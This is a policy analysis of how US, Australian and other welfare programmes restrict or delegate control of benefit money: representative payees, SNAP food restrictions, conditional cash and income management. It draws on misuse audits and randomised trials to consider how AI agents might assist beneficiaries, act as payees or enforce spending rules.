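# Representative Payees and Restricted Benefits as Evidence for AI Agents That Control Welfare Money

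## How states restrict benefit money, and where an agent would fit

Most welfare states pay most cash benefits directly to the person who qualifies, who can then spend the money without asking anyone. In some programmes, the state may instead give the money to a third party to hold, put it on a card that works only for certain goods, or pay only families that send their children to school. Here, the payer is the state body that funds a benefit and sets its rules, and the beneficiary is the person the benefit is for.

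These arrangements are decades old, but they are now relevant to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as making payments or filing forms. An agent that handled welfare money would take over work that relatives, charities, shops and card networks do now. Most of the evidence is about those people and programmes, so conclusions about agents are usually inferred from it.

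### Representative payees

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two income programmes: Social Security, mainly for retired and disabled workers and their families, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with little money who are elderly, blind or disabled. When SSA finds that someone cannot manage these payments, it appoints a person or organisation, called a representative payee, to receive and manage the money for them. In fiscal 2024 about 5.7 million payees managed roughly $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). Just over half of those people were children. Payees served a little over a tenth of everyone who received money from SSA that year.

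Almost every child on these programmes has a payee. SSA presumes that adults can manage their own benefits unless a court has found them legally incompetent or SSA has information suggesting they can't. It may then ask a doctor for a statement, interview the person, or hear from family and friends.

In an invented example, a woman of 52 lives on SSI in a state that adds nothing to the federal payment. Her electricity has been cut off twice because she forgot to pay the bill, and after an interview and a doctor's letter the Social Security Administration (SSA) appoints her sister as payee. The sister now receives the woman's $994 a month, the 2026 federal maximum for an individual according to SSA's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Benefits* (2026). SSA will raise the maximum to $1,029 in January 2027. The sister pays $560 in rent and $85 for electricity, spends $220 on food,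 gives her $90 for clothes and pocket money, and saves the remaining $39 in the beneficiary's name.

The sister is a typical choice, since family members serve more than 85% of beneficiaries who have payees. A beneficiary can name up to three preferred people in advance, and SSA must consider them first. It interviews candidates face to face when practical, verifies their identity, and checks for serious convictions and whether they were ever removed as a payee for misuse. It generally rejects people the beneficiary owes money. Organisations make up less than 1% of payees but serve about 10% of beneficiaries with payees, or an average of 13 or more people each. Most payees need no training, and most are not allowed to charge a fee.

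Monitoring is light relative to the sums involved. SSA reviews a written account from certain payees at least once a year, but it exempts some relatives, including spouses and custodial parents. They only have to keep records in case SSA asks for them. State disability-rights organisations also visit some payees, generally every three to four years, and may interview the beneficiary and review the payee's financial records.

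Misuse means a payee's use of benefits for anything other than the beneficiary's use and benefit, including theft and unauthorised fees. If the sister puts the $39 into her own petrol tank, that is misuse, and she must repay it. If she spends the month's food money on a large television for the beneficiary's flat, that is improper use. The spending is unwise, but the beneficiary still gets something from it, so SSA does not count it as misuse. Counts of abuse depend a good deal on this distinction between misuse and improper use.

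### SNAP

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, is a restricted benefit, meaning one that can be spent only on certain goods or in certain places. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the allowances, and states run the programme, loading a balance each month onto a card that households use at food shops. *SNAP* (2026), a USDA memorandum to state agencies, lists the maximum from October 2026 as $306 a month for one person and $1,023 for a family of four in the 48 contiguous states. The minimum for a household of one or two is $25.

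Federal law has long barred people from buying alcohol and tobacco with SNAP benefits. In 2026 states began to exclude some foods as well, under USDA waivers. A single man in Boise, Idaho, whose income is low enough for the full $306 a month, has about $10 a day to spend on food such as rice, chicken or tinned soup. Under Idaho's waiver, which had a target start date of 15 February 2026, he cannot use his benefits for soda or candy, but he can still buy them with other money.

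USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, a running list, showed 23 states with approvals on 12 November 2026, but a federal court had vacated four of those approvals in June. Of the other 19 states, 13 had target start dates no later than 1 December 2026, and the remaining six had dates between February 2027 and February 2028. Utah excludes only soft drinks, while Florida also excludes energy drinks, candy and prepared desserts. Arkansas's exclusions include fruit and vegetable drinks with less than 50% natural juice. Software that applies these rules therefore needs a different version for nearly every state, and Nebraska, which began with soda, soft drinks and energy drinks, will need a second version when it adds candy in March 2027. A till with the wrong list will make some false refusals, blocking purchases that the rules allow.

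### Conditional, labelled and unconditional cash

A conditional cash transfer pays a household only if it meets a condition, most often keeping a child in school or taking the child for regular health checks. The household can spend the money on anything. Mexico and Brazil developed the model in the 1990s, and more than sixty governments now use it, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The largest scheme, Brazil's Bolsa Família, supports over 46 million people a year.

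Suppose a mother with a nine-year-old son is eligible for $40 a month. In a conditional programme, the school reports his attendance, and the payer withholds the money if he misses too many days. In a labelled cash transfer, the payer tells her the $40 is for her son's schooling but does not check his attendance, and she receives the money whether or not he goes. Unconditional cash is the same $40 with no stated purpose. In all three, she can spend it on shoes, rent or cigarettes.

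Only the conditional version requires someone to collect attendance or clinic records and match them to payments. J-PAL counts this monitoring as an added cost that rises with the strictness of the system. Conditional programs can also fail where schools and clinics are poor or far away, because families cannot meet a condition that depends on a service they cannot reach.

### Income management

Australia's income management moves part of a welfare payment to a card that blocks some purchases. It began in 2007 as part of a federal intervention in the Northern Territory. The scheme covered people on income support in 73 prescribed Indigenous communities, and the legislation limited the application of the Racial Discrimination Act to allow this, according to an Australian parliamentary committee report. In 2010 Parliament lifted that limit and extended the scheme to the whole territory. The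 Cashless Debit Card, a separate trial that began in 2016, restricted 80% of payments in several other regions until a new government abolished it in 2022.

Two versions now run side by side. People on the older one use a BasicsCard, which works only at certain businesses. Since September 2023 new entrants have received a SmartCard, a Visa debit card that most shops accept. On 3 July 2026 the two versions covered 33,069 people, of whom 25,517 were on the SmartCard scheme and 30,757 lived in the Northern Territory, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Management (IM) and enhanced IM* (2026). According to the Australian Greens' statement *Labor extends racist and failed compulsory income management indefinitely* (2026), a ministerial instrument of 24 June 2026 removed the scheme's expiry clauses, leaving it with no planned end, and the party's attempt to overturn the instrument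 in the Senate failed on 7 September.

A single man of 30 in Katherine, in the Northern Territory, comes under the scheme if he has received JobSeeker, the unemployment payment, for more than 12 of the last 24 months. No official has to find that he handles money badly. Under the rule in Services Australia's *Youth and long-term payment recipients*, half of his regular payment and all of any advance go to the restricted account, and the rest goes to his ordinary bank account. At the rate in the Department of Social Services' *Social Security Payment Parameters* (2026), a single person without children receives $833.70 (Australian dollars) a fortnight, or $1,667.40 over four weeks. Of that four-week total, he would have $833.70 in the restricted account, to spend with the SmartCard, and $833.70 to spend freely. If a child protection officer had referred him, the restricted share would be 70%,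 leaving him $500.22 over the four weeks to spend as he chose. In Cape York, Queensland, a local commission can set the share as high as 90%.

SmartCard holders can pay rent and electricity by direct debit, buy groceries and shop online. According to the Department of Social Services' *Enhanced Income Management and the SmartCard*, they cannot use the card to buy alcohol, homebrew kits, tobacco, pornography or some gift cards, to gamble, or to withdraw cash. Much of the blocking depends on the type of shop. SmartCard's *Merchants Overview* explains that the card fails automatically at merchants whose main business is excluded goods and works automatically at merchants that sell none. A shop that sells both bread and beer fits neither category, and blocking the card there would stop holders from buying bread as well as beer.

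### Three powers

Each of these programmes divides up three powers: holding the money, deciding what it may buy, and checking how it was spent. The table shows who has each power.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who decides what it may buy | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative payee | The payee | The payee, who must meet the beneficiary's needs | SSA, through accounts and visits, with exemptions for some relatives |
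| SNAP | The beneficiary, on a card | USDA and the state set the limits; the beneficiary chooses within them | The shop, at the till, before the money moves |
| Conditional cash | The household | The household | The payer, which checks behaviour and ignores spending |
| Labelled cash | The household | The household | Nobody |
| Income management | The beneficiary, in two accounts | The payer limits one account; the other is free | The card system, at the moment of purchase |

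The payee arrangement gives one person the most power over the money and relies on later checks to catch abuse. SNAP and income management do most of their checking at checkout, so beneficiaries learn there whether a purchase is allowed. This leaves less to audit later, but any error in the list of permitted purchases immediately affects the shopper.

The programmes also differ in whom they restrict. SSA must find that a particular adult cannot manage their benefits before it appoints a payee. A state's SNAP list applies to every household on the programme, however well it budgets, and income management covers most of its participants because they belong to a class, such as long-term recipients. One person can face several sets of restrictions at once. If the woman on SSI lived in Idaho and also received SNAP, her sister would control the $994 under a broad duty to meet her needs, while the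 state's list would limit which items she could buy with her SNAP balance.

### Three places for an agent

An AI agent could help the beneficiary, act as the payee, or enforce the payer's restrictions. The same software might fill any of these roles, but its powers and duties would differ in each.

A helper explains rules, fills in forms and chases missing payments, but holds no money and has no authority over purchases. Propel, a US company that makes an app for SNAP households, has already built something close to this. Its *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a chat assistant that the company tested nationwide with people whose monthly deposit had not arrived. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits* sorts the humans who do this work by liability into assisters, such as outreach workers; preparers, who answer legally for what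 they submit; and representatives, who act fully in the applicant's place. The company argues that AI agents should start as assisters because they cannot incur liability under current US law. This is a good argument about where to begin, but a company could accept liability for its agent, which would reopen the question of what the agent may do.

An agent acting as payee would receive the money and spend it. SSA appoints people and organisations as payees, and its interviews and criminal-record checks are designed for a person or institution that can answer for its conduct. A more plausible route is for an organisation that is already payee for dozens of people to hand routine bill-paying to an agent. The organisation would still have to account to SSA for the money and repay anything misused.

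The enforcer works for the payer, approving or refusing purchases or looking for breaches afterwards. Fixed lists and merchant blocks do this now, and programmable digital currency, which is money with spending rules written into it, would do it in the payment itself. State agencies have so far used AI for eligibility and paperwork, so an agent that polices purchases would be a further step. USDA (2025) describes a voice agent in Arizona that takes households' periodic reports by telephone, and virtual agents in Georgia that accept changes of address and flag the case for a human worker, who makes any update that calls for judgement. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are deploying more such systems and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

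A shopping order shows how the three differ. The man in Boise asks an agent to buy groceries with his SNAP balance, and his list includes cola. A helper can tell him that he can't use SNAP for the cola and offer to charge it to his own debit card. An enforcer refuses the item and has no duty to suggest another way to pay. An agent that held all his money, as a payee does, would have to judge whether cola is a reasonable use of his other cash, a judgment about his welfare that can't be made from the state's list.

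Payees already face a form of split loyalty, which arises when an agent, human or software, owes duties to both payer and beneficiary and their interests differ. A payee is a fiduciary, legally bound to act in the beneficiary's interest when managing the benefit, but must also tell SSA about changes that may affect it. If a woman on SSI takes a part-time job, her sister, as payee, has to report the earnings even though the report may reduce the payment. A state that gave an AI agent both a beneficiary's money and a set of spending limits would put the agent in the same position by design.

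### Four questions for the evidence

Whether such an agent is a good idea depends partly on three questions that the older arrangements have already tested. The first is how often people who control benefit money take or waste it, and how often anyone notices. The second is whether control leaves beneficiaries better fed, housed, schooled or treated than plain cash would. The third is how control affects dignity. A restriction might improve outcomes and still shame people at the till or damage relations between sisters, so dignity needs separate evidence, which comes mostly from surveys and interviews.

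A beneficiary can appeal to SSA against the finding that she needs a payee or against the choice of payee. The man in Katherine can seek a review or apply for a 12-month exemption. These routes concern a person's standing in the programme. A wrongly refused bag of groceries is a much smaller matter, but the shopper needs an answer before the shop closes.

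## Audits and case records: how often people who hold benefit money abuse it

### What counts as misuse

US law did not define payee misuse until the Social Security Protection Act of 2004, which defines it as any use of the money that is not for the beneficiary. According to the Social Security Advisory Board's *Disability Programs in the 21st Century*, the Act resulted from a scandal in 2000, when a television newsmagazine reported that one payee had misused $213,000 belonging to 146 beneficiaries.

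The Act also ordered a study of payees, which SSA commissioned from the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that advises the government. The report's chapter *Defining and Discovering Misuse* (2007) also covers two failings milder than misuse. One is improper use, such as unwisely buying the beneficiary a large television. The other is a violation, a breach of a payee's duties such as failing to keep records or report a change of address. SSA had no formal definition of a violation and no penalty for one.

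The woman in the earlier example, who receives her sister's $994 a month, commits a violation if she pays it into her own bank account, but it is not misuse as long as she spends the money on her sister. If the sister goes to jail for two months, she loses her right to the payments for that time. If the payee tells nobody and saves the money for her sister, SSA has made an overpayment and the payee has committed a violation, but if she spends it on herself, it is misuse. In both cases, SSA sees a payment going out as usual.

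SSA staff also had reasons not to label a case as misuse. They told the Council that a typical misuse case took at least ten hours to document and that nobody encouraged them to do it. Many instead recorded an overpayment, or replaced the payee and noted that they had found "a more suitable payee". Some believed that investigators would not take a case below about $20,000. The typical recorded case was far smaller, so many thefts probably never entered the count.

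### Why the official rate was so low

In 2001 an SSA official told Congress that payees misused funds in less than 0.01% of cases. That would be fewer than 530 of the 5.3 million payees at the time of the study. SSA based this figure on complaints, small random audits and an annual accounting form.

SSA's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), which oversees the agency independently, occasionally audited a simple random sample of about 250 payees and apparently never found a case of misuse. Its 2005 review covered 275 payees serving 359 beneficiaries. The office concluded that 356 of the beneficiaries had their needs met and reached no conclusion on the other three.

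Auditors can learn very little about a rare offence from a sample of that size. If one payee in 500 were a misuser, a random sample of 275 would contain no misusers about 58% of the time. Finding none in 275 rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.1%, which is more than a hundred times the official figure, and even this assumes that the auditors would recognise misuse when they saw it.

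The accounting form was even weaker. SSA printed the year's total benefit on the form, and payees wrote in how much they had spent in a few broad categories. A payee could hide misuse by making the categories add up to the printed total. SSA also approved forms that did not add up, including one with a printed total of $26,102 on which the payee claimed to have spent $58,596 on food and housing. On another form, a payee who was the beneficiary's daughter wrote that at least $40,000 of a $70,687 lump sum had gone to her, for her debts and a house. The Council called this patently misuse, but SSA's records did not mark her as a misuser.

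The National Research Council's *New Approaches to Detect Misuse* (2007) calls this monitoring an "empty threat", because payees could easily learn that plausible numbers brought no follow-up. SSA also stored the forms only as images, so nobody could search the figures for odd patterns. The Council allowed that the form may still have deterred some people.

The study's own survey could not measure misuse either. Interviewers spoke to about 5,000 payees and 2,500 beneficiaries, and nearly 95% of the beneficiaries said they were satisfied with their payee. Only 37 beneficiaries gave consistent accounts of going without something they needed, and their answers alone did not show whether a payee was at fault, because the benefit may have been too small. Nine payees did not know where their beneficiary was. The interviewers could not find these beneficiaries either, although SSA was still paying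 their benefits. Weighted to the whole programme, these payments came to nearly $54 million a year.

### Auditing the likeliest cases

The Council then looked for payees who were more likely to misuse benefits. It chose 15 characteristics from SSA's records and gave each payee one point for each that applied. The characteristics included not being a relative, living apart from the beneficiary, being under 50, having no telephone number on file, having a felony conviction, and having lost the role of payee at least twice. Of more than 5,000 payees, 288 had high scores.

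The committee could not afford to see them all, so it called in 99 payees from six states. It could not find four of them, and 19 did not turn up. Teams of two, including one person with financial expertise, went through bank accounts and receipts with each of the remaining 76.

| Type of payee | Cases | Misuse | Uncertain | No misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed guardians and conservators | 36 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
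| People running group homes | 17 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All others | 23 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 16 | 17 | 43 |

About a fifth of these payees had misused money. The rate was 41% in group homes and 6% among court-appointed payees. Court-appointed payees usually had orderly records, which the Council attributed more to the courts' requirements than to SSA's.

Many of the misuse cases were less clear-cut than theft. One woman looked after three elderly people in her home and pooled all their benefits. She spent the money on food, clothes, medicine, a weekly group dinner out and maintaining her own car, and kept no records. The Council classed this as misuse because some of the money helped support her too. Another payee charged each beneficiary $25 a month. The "uncertain" cases often involved missing records. SSA did not penalise payees who kept none, so a dishonest payee was better off without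 them.

From this the study projected that audits of the more than 40,000 payees with the high-risk characteristics would probably reveal about 7,000 misusers and another 7,000 possible misusers, according to the National Academies' release *Most Social Security 'Representative Payees' Perform Duties Well* (2007). The release gives the resulting rate as about 0.2% of payees. Of the 5.3 million payees, 7,000 is 0.13% and all 14,000 is 0.26%. Even the lower rate is at least 13 times SSA's.

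The 0.2% is best read as a rough minimum. The Council warned that its 76 cases could not be used to estimate a rate for all payees, because it had interviewed nobody with a low score. The projection therefore leaves out any misusers among the other roughly 5.2 million payees. It also leaves out mothers of child beneficiaries, whom the committee did not call in, although they made up 54.5% of all payees and were the largest group of known misusers. The 23 payees who disappeared or did not attend may have included more misusers than those who attended. The projection also rests on only 16 confirmed cases, so the estimate of 7,000 could be far too high or too low.

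The score also flags many honest people. SSA researchers reported in *Selected Characteristics and Self-Perceived Performance of Individual ... Representative Payees* (2009) that the average individual payee had just over three of the 14 characteristics the researchers could check. That average is probably too high, because it includes a finding that 78% of payees served four or more beneficiaries, which can't be right when 5.3 million payees served about 7 million people. Even so, most payees have at least one of the characteristics, and some, such as being under 50, are weak grounds for suspicion. The score is therefore more useful for choosing whom to audit than for deciding who may serve.

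### What the recorded cases look like

The National Research Council's *In-Depth Study of Misuse* (2007) also reviewed the cases SSA had already recorded. In March 2005, SSA's system held 14.3 million past and present payees, of whom 11,464 (0.08%) had a misuse label, or about 882 a year since the system began in 1992. Of the labelled payees, 2,359 were still serving, on behalf of 3,620 beneficiaries.

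Reviewers read 291 of the case files. The median amount misused was $2,442, and 35% of cases involved a single month's benefit. The largest amount was $45,000, taken over more than nine years. SSA had recovered money in only 32 of the 103 cases with information on recovery. Staff also found that 26 of the first 500 payees they sampled had been wrongly labeled as misusers.

In just over half of the files with an explanation, the explanation was that SSA was paying someone who did not have the beneficiary in their care. Most of these payees were parents, often separated. One mother of four kept nearly $9,000 over 26 months after her 16-year-old son had moved out, married and started work. She saw the benefit as a family allowance and said that giving him his share would have left the other children in need. This is misuse under the Act, though it has little in common with the scandal of 2000.

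These cases show a gap in the exemption of custodial parents from annual accounts. Of the 123 payees in the files who had custody when they applied, 65 had lost it by the time of the misuse. SSA exempts a parent because the child lives at home, but it relies on the parent to report when the child leaves.

### What happened to allegations

Social Security staff do not always investigate reported misuse. For *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023), the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG) randomly sampled 100 of the 14,877 pending allegations that staff had entered between October 2017 and September 2020. Staff had failed to investigate 81 of the 100 properly or promptly. In 45 of those, they had not taken the first steps, and in another 29 they had contacted the beneficiary but never the payee.

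By July 2023, SSA had kept paying the accused payees for an average of 50 months. One allegation concerned misuse that began in June 2018. Five years later, nobody had investigated it, and the payee had received $44,474.

The 81 payees had received $1,250,455 in total. SSA OIG scaled this up from 100 cases to 14,877 and estimated $186 million, with a 90% interval of $135 million to $237 million. The estimate covers everything SSA paid the accused payees, including any money they spent on the beneficiary's rent and food. It is therefore the most they could have taken from those payments. SSA OIG did not estimate in the audit how much they took.

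Staff have logged an average of 11,329 allegations a year since 2011, or about one for every 500 of today's payees. The match with the Council's 0.2% is probably a coincidence, because some allegations are false, several may concern the same payee, and many misusers are never reported.

SSA's computer system sent staff only one alert for each allegation, when it was entered, so a case could stay pending indefinitely if the first employee to get the alert did nothing. One of SSA's ten regions avoided this by requesting a report of all its allegations more than 365 days old. It had four allegations from 2011 through 2022 awaiting a decision. The other nine regions had an average of 5,425 each, or about 48,800 together, more than a third of all the allegations logged in those years.

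This is a striking result for a simple list of old cases, but a region can also clear its backlog by closing cases carelessly. SSA OIG reported no separate check on the quality of that region's decisions. It did check 50 completed cases nationally, all involving payees with 15 or more beneficiaries, and found fault with 23, of which 22 had no ledgers or receipts to support the decision. Some complaints need little paperwork. If a beneficiary complains only that his payee won't buy him a large television, for example, staff can close the case at once, because refusing is not misuse. But in 20 of the faulty cases, according to the notes, staff had reviewed evidence before closing them informally, and nobody could check their reasoning afterwards.

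Victims of proven misuse did not always get their money back. When the payee is an organisation, or a person serving 15 or more people, SSA must repay the beneficiary without waiting to recover the money. In 19 of 50 sampled cases it had not done so, and it owed those beneficiaries $47,035. Sixteen of them were dead by August 2021, and staff had not properly traced their estates. The rule does not cover individuals serving fewer than 15 people, so a woman whose sister took her benefits would generally have to wait until SSA recovered the money.

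### Repairs and reviews since 2023

SSA agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations. SSA OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026) lists three of them as still open on 29 January 2026. SSA had yet to correct the 135 sampled cases that still needed action, work through the other 14,777 pending allegations, or set up a routine for pursuing organisations that owed money. It was still deciding "whether and when" to release the old cases to staff, but expected to finish all three tasks by the end of September 2026. The other three recommendations, on refresher training, system alerts and documentation, were not listed as open, which suggests that SSA had carried them out. If so, it should now handle new allegations better than it handled the old ones.

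An earlier audit, from 2021, left SSA to deal with 1,208 beneficiaries whose payees had misused money. SSA later reported action on 1,177 of them, but it reimbursed the beneficiary in only 67 cases. In 468 it took the next collection step, such as sending the payee a bill, and in 376 it suspended the debt. SSA OIG could not confirm these figures from the information SSA sent. SSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that SSA has been clearing recommendations in general, with 137 outstanding, down from 265 a year earlier.

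SSA sometimes withholds benefits while it looks for a payee, and a September 2025 audit found that it had failed to pay 42 sampled beneficiaries $185,267 that it owed them. For the rest of the group they were sampled from, the unpaid amount was about $10.7 million. Records of misuse don't include these losses because there was no payee.

A 2018 law requires SSA to spend at least $25 million a year on grants for state disability-rights organisations to visit payees, according to SSA OIG's *Representative Payee Reviews and Educational Visits* (2024). In the 2023–24 programme year, these organisations interviewed 3,745 payees and spoke to 18,680 beneficiaries, guardians and others, according to *Representative Payee Review Program* (2025) by their national association, the National Disability Rights Network (NDRN). The organisations made 2,018 referrals, which put payees and beneficiaries in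 touch with other services and are not findings of misuse.

The visited payees served 222,862 people, or about 60 each, whereas the average payee serves between one and two, so the visits go mainly to organisations. That is a sensible way to reach many beneficiaries cheaply, but it leaves most parents and other relatives unvisited, even though they are involved in most of the recorded misuse.

SSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 4th Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan* (2026) lists two audits planned for August 2026. One covers payees with criminal convictions. The other covers parents who receive a child's benefit as payee and whose own benefits SSA had already suspended because it found that no child was in their care.

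### What transaction records would catch

In 2002 SSA OIG argued for putting payees' money on stored-value cards, to give SSA an electronic record of most purchases. SSA declined to run a test. In 2007 the Council again recommended a test, this time with debit cards linked to bank accounts, which carry stronger consumer protections. It had in mind a low-cost account that the Treasury had already designed, with a fee of no more than $3 a month and at least four cash withdrawals. For payees with a single beneficiary, SSA could then collect bank statements instead of the accounting form. It could also look for unusual spending, block purchases at certain shops, and notice when savings passed $2,000, the limit for SSI.

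Such a record would settle some of the cases above and be no help in others.

| Failure | What the card record would contain | What else SSA would need |
|---|---|---|
| Payee charges an illegal fee | A regular transfer to the payee | Little or nothing |
| Payee pools several people's money | Transfers to a shared account | Records of that account |
| Payee shops for herself | The shop, date and amount | Evidence of whom the purchase was for |
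| Payee withdraws cash | The amount | Receipts, or the beneficiary's account |
| Child has moved to another home | Ordinary household spending | Custody, school or foster-care records |
| Beneficiary has died or gone to jail | Possibly ordinary spending | Death and prison records |
| Beneficiary goes without food or medicine | Little spending on them | A visit or interview |

If the sister pays $39 at a petrol station with the beneficiary's card, the bank statement is the same whether she was filling up for her own commute, which is misuse, or to drive the beneficiary to a clinic, which is a proper expense. The mother who kept her son's benefit would probably also have had a statement that looked proper, with groceries and children's clothes. Since custody accounts for about half of the explained cases, a card record would miss much of the misuse that SSA already knows about.

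Similarly, some payees hide a beneficiary's death and keep collecting the benefits. In a 2026 case reported by SSA OIG, a payee pleaded guilty to stealing more than $100,000 meant for a beneficiary whose death she had not reported. She collected the money from October 2022 through August 2025. Checking death records could have stopped the theft much sooner than any analysis of her purchases.

None of these audits involved an AI agent, so applying them to one is an inference. An agent that paid bills as a payee would keep a complete record by default and would have no personal expenses, such as fuel for a car, to spend the money on. But it would keep paying for a child who had moved out unless someone told it or it could check custody records.

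An agent that searched payees' transactions for misuse could flag far more honest payees than misusers. Suppose 0.2% of today's 5.7 million payees are misusers, or 11,400 people, and the agent catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payees. These error rates are invented and fairly generous to the agent. One pass through the records would produce about 67,000 flags, about 57,000 of them on honest payees. That is about six times as many cases as SSA staff now log in a year, and a person would have to check whether the spending in each case was for the beneficiary.

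## Randomised trials of representative payees and money management

To test whether beneficiaries would do better managing their own money, researchers need to compare them with similar people who have no payee. Audits can show that a payee stole, but they don't provide this comparison. Ordinary records are a poor source for it because SSA appoints payees for adults whose affairs are already going badly. Random assignment avoids this problem, but few researchers have tried it. Their trials involve adults with severe mental illness, addiction or both, many of them veterans. None include children, who make up just over half of the people with payees.

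*Outcomes of Managing Disability Benefits Among Patients With Substance Dependence* (Ries et al., 2004) cites a study that suggests why controlling patients' money might help. Among people with schizophrenia who used cocaine, blood cocaine levels and hospital admissions both peaked at the start of the month, when disability benefits arrived, and dropped by the middle of the month as the money ran out. A payee who paid the rent first and gave out the rest in small amounts might reduce those peaks.

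### A payee service tied to psychiatric care

Of the randomised trials, *Randomized Trial of Psychiatric Care With Representative Payeeship* (Conrad and colleagues, 2006) comes closest to testing payees themselves. Its 184 participants were patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who had a serious mental illness and whose trouble with money put them at risk of homelessness. For 94 of them, a community agency called I-PLUS offered to act as payee and kept in touch with their clinicians about rent and bills. The other 90 had usual care, in which a case manager could help them find a payee elsewhere. Participants in both groups could decline a payee.

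Setting up the payee arrangement usually took four or five months. After a year, I-PLUS was payee for 29 of the 94 patients offered the service (31%). Two others had a payee from elsewhere, so about two thirds of the group had no payee. In usual care, 13 of the 90 patients (14%) had a payee.

Among the 149 patients who gave a 12-month interview, the researchers still compared everyone offered the service with everyone in usual care, which keeps most of the benefit of random assignment. They used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. This halves the p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the service did nothing) compared with the usual two-tailed test. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The effects and p-values in the table come from the trial and from *A Systematic Review of Health Outcomes Associated With Provision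 of Representative Payee Services*. The last column doubles the p-values to give their two-tailed equivalents.

| Outcome at 12 months | I-PLUS group against usual care | Reported p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money mismanagement | Lower | below .001 | below .002 |
| Drug use | Half a month less, over six months | .02 | .04 |
| Quality of life | Half a point higher on a seven-point scale | .03 | .06 |
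| Alcohol use | Lower | .04 | .08 |
| Homelessness | 11 fewer days in six months | .06 | .12 |

Under the stricter test, only the results for money management and drug use stay significant. Psychiatric symptoms did not differ significantly under either test.

Payees also seem unlikely to explain all of this. Because of the trial, about 19 more people in every 100 had a payee. If payees alone produced the 11-day fall in homelessness, each extra payee must have prevented about 59 days of it on average in six months. That is possible for someone who would otherwise have spent most of the winter in shelters, but it is a large effect. Conrad and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have given more attention to their patients' money, and that patients who never enrolled may have changed their habits because they saw a payee as a threat.

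In a separate analysis, the 25 patients who banked with I-PLUS and had complete data did significantly better than the usual-care group. But they had chosen to hand over their money and had kept up with months of paperwork, so they may have been more likely to improve anyway.

Eight of the 13 payees in the usual-care group were wives, mothers or other relatives. The trial therefore compared a professional agency mostly with family payees and with no payee, so it can't show whether a typical payee, such as a sister, helps.

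### Releasing money according to behaviour

The trial by Ries and colleagues included 41 patients with severe mental illness and alcohol or drug dependence, whose mental health centre was already their payee. The centre paid everyone's rent and gave out the rest of their benefits in instalments. For 27 weeks, it managed payments according to behaviour for 22 patients and kept a fixed schedule for the other 19. It could change the timing of payments and the mix of cash and vouchers, but it did not reduce anyone's benefit.

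Each week a case manager scored the patient's substance use, attendance at treatment and handling of money. Patients on the behaviour-based system received $7 in cash for a good week, $3 in cash and $4 in food vouchers for a middling one, and $7 in food vouchers for a bad one. Patients on the fixed schedule got roughly the middling award every week, whatever they did. Case managers could also make patients who did badly come in more often for their money, but rarely did.

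Patients on the behaviour-based system drank in fewer weeks, used alcohol or drugs in fewer weeks, and had much better money management scores. Drug use alone fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Clinicians removed five patients from the research arrangement for their safety, usually after spending on drugs had led to risky behaviour. All five were on the fixed schedule. But adverse events such as hospital stays and jail were more common in the behaviour-based group, both before and during the trial.

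These results are weaker than they look. The case managers who scored the patients also ran the awards, so they knew which group each patient was in. Alcohol leaves the body too quickly for a weekly urine test to catch most drinking, so the alcohol result probably depends heavily on their scores. Because the monthly rule rarely took effect, the trial mostly tested a $7 weekly award that patients received for taking part in the study. The trial is therefore poor evidence for withholding someone's benefits until they change their behaviour.

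### An adviser who stores money by consent

Marc Rosen, a psychiatrist at Yale, and his colleagues developed a treatment in which an adviser gives patients budgeting advice and, if they agree, stores their money. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Money Management-Based Substance Use Intervention* (Rosen, Carroll, Stefanovics and colleagues, 2009) tested a mild version with 85 veterans. Of these, 44 had an adviser with whom they could leave a chequebook or bank card, while the other 41 had a budgeting workbook and help from the same staff.

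Three quarters of the adviser group handed over a chequebook, though six people later took theirs back. The adviser also asked patients who wanted money for something unplanned to request it in writing and wait two working days, but only five of the 44 agreed to wait even a day.

Patients in the adviser group reported abstinence from both alcohol and cocaine at 88% of checks, compared with 86% in the workbook group. Their urine tests were free of cocaine 92% of the time, compared with 88% in the workbook group. Neither difference was significant, and abstinence was so high in both groups that there was little room for a difference. A broader score of drug and alcohol problems improved more in the adviser group. Among the 37 patients who mainly used cocaine, urine tests also improved more with the adviser, but this was an extra analysis made after the main one.

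Rosen and colleagues (2010), in *Advisor-Teller Money Manager (ATM) Therapy for Substance Use Disorders*, then tested a stronger version with 90 patients of a community mental health centre, most of them on disability benefits. In this version, a therapist could hold a patient's money in an account that the patient couldn't access alone. The 47 patients in this group met the therapist weekly, withdrew the money they had budgeted, and gave breath and urine samples. The other 43 received a workbook and occasional help with it.

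The adviser group used less cocaine than the workbook group, with a large effect of 0.74 standard deviations on urine tests. The patients' regular clinicians also rated the adviser group's drug use lower. Drinking and psychiatric functioning did not differ between the groups. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a later analysis by Black and Rosen found that abstinence held steady with the adviser and fell with the workbook. The adviser may therefore have helped more by preventing relapses than by reducing existing use.

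Of the 46 patients, 37 let the therapist store cash, a chequebook or both. Those who did were no more likely to stay off cocaine than those who didn't, and nor were those who came to more sessions. These results don't support the obvious explanation that the treatment worked by putting money out of reach, but with so few patients, neither comparison could detect a modest effect.

Although the scheme was voluntary, ten patients in the adviser group had acquired a payee or a conservator (a court-appointed manager) within a year, against two in the workbook group. Rosen and colleagues thought that most of them wanted to keep getting help, but some payees were appointed after a clinical decline or closer attention from clinicians or SSA. One patient assaulted the therapist when his benefit cheque had not arrived.

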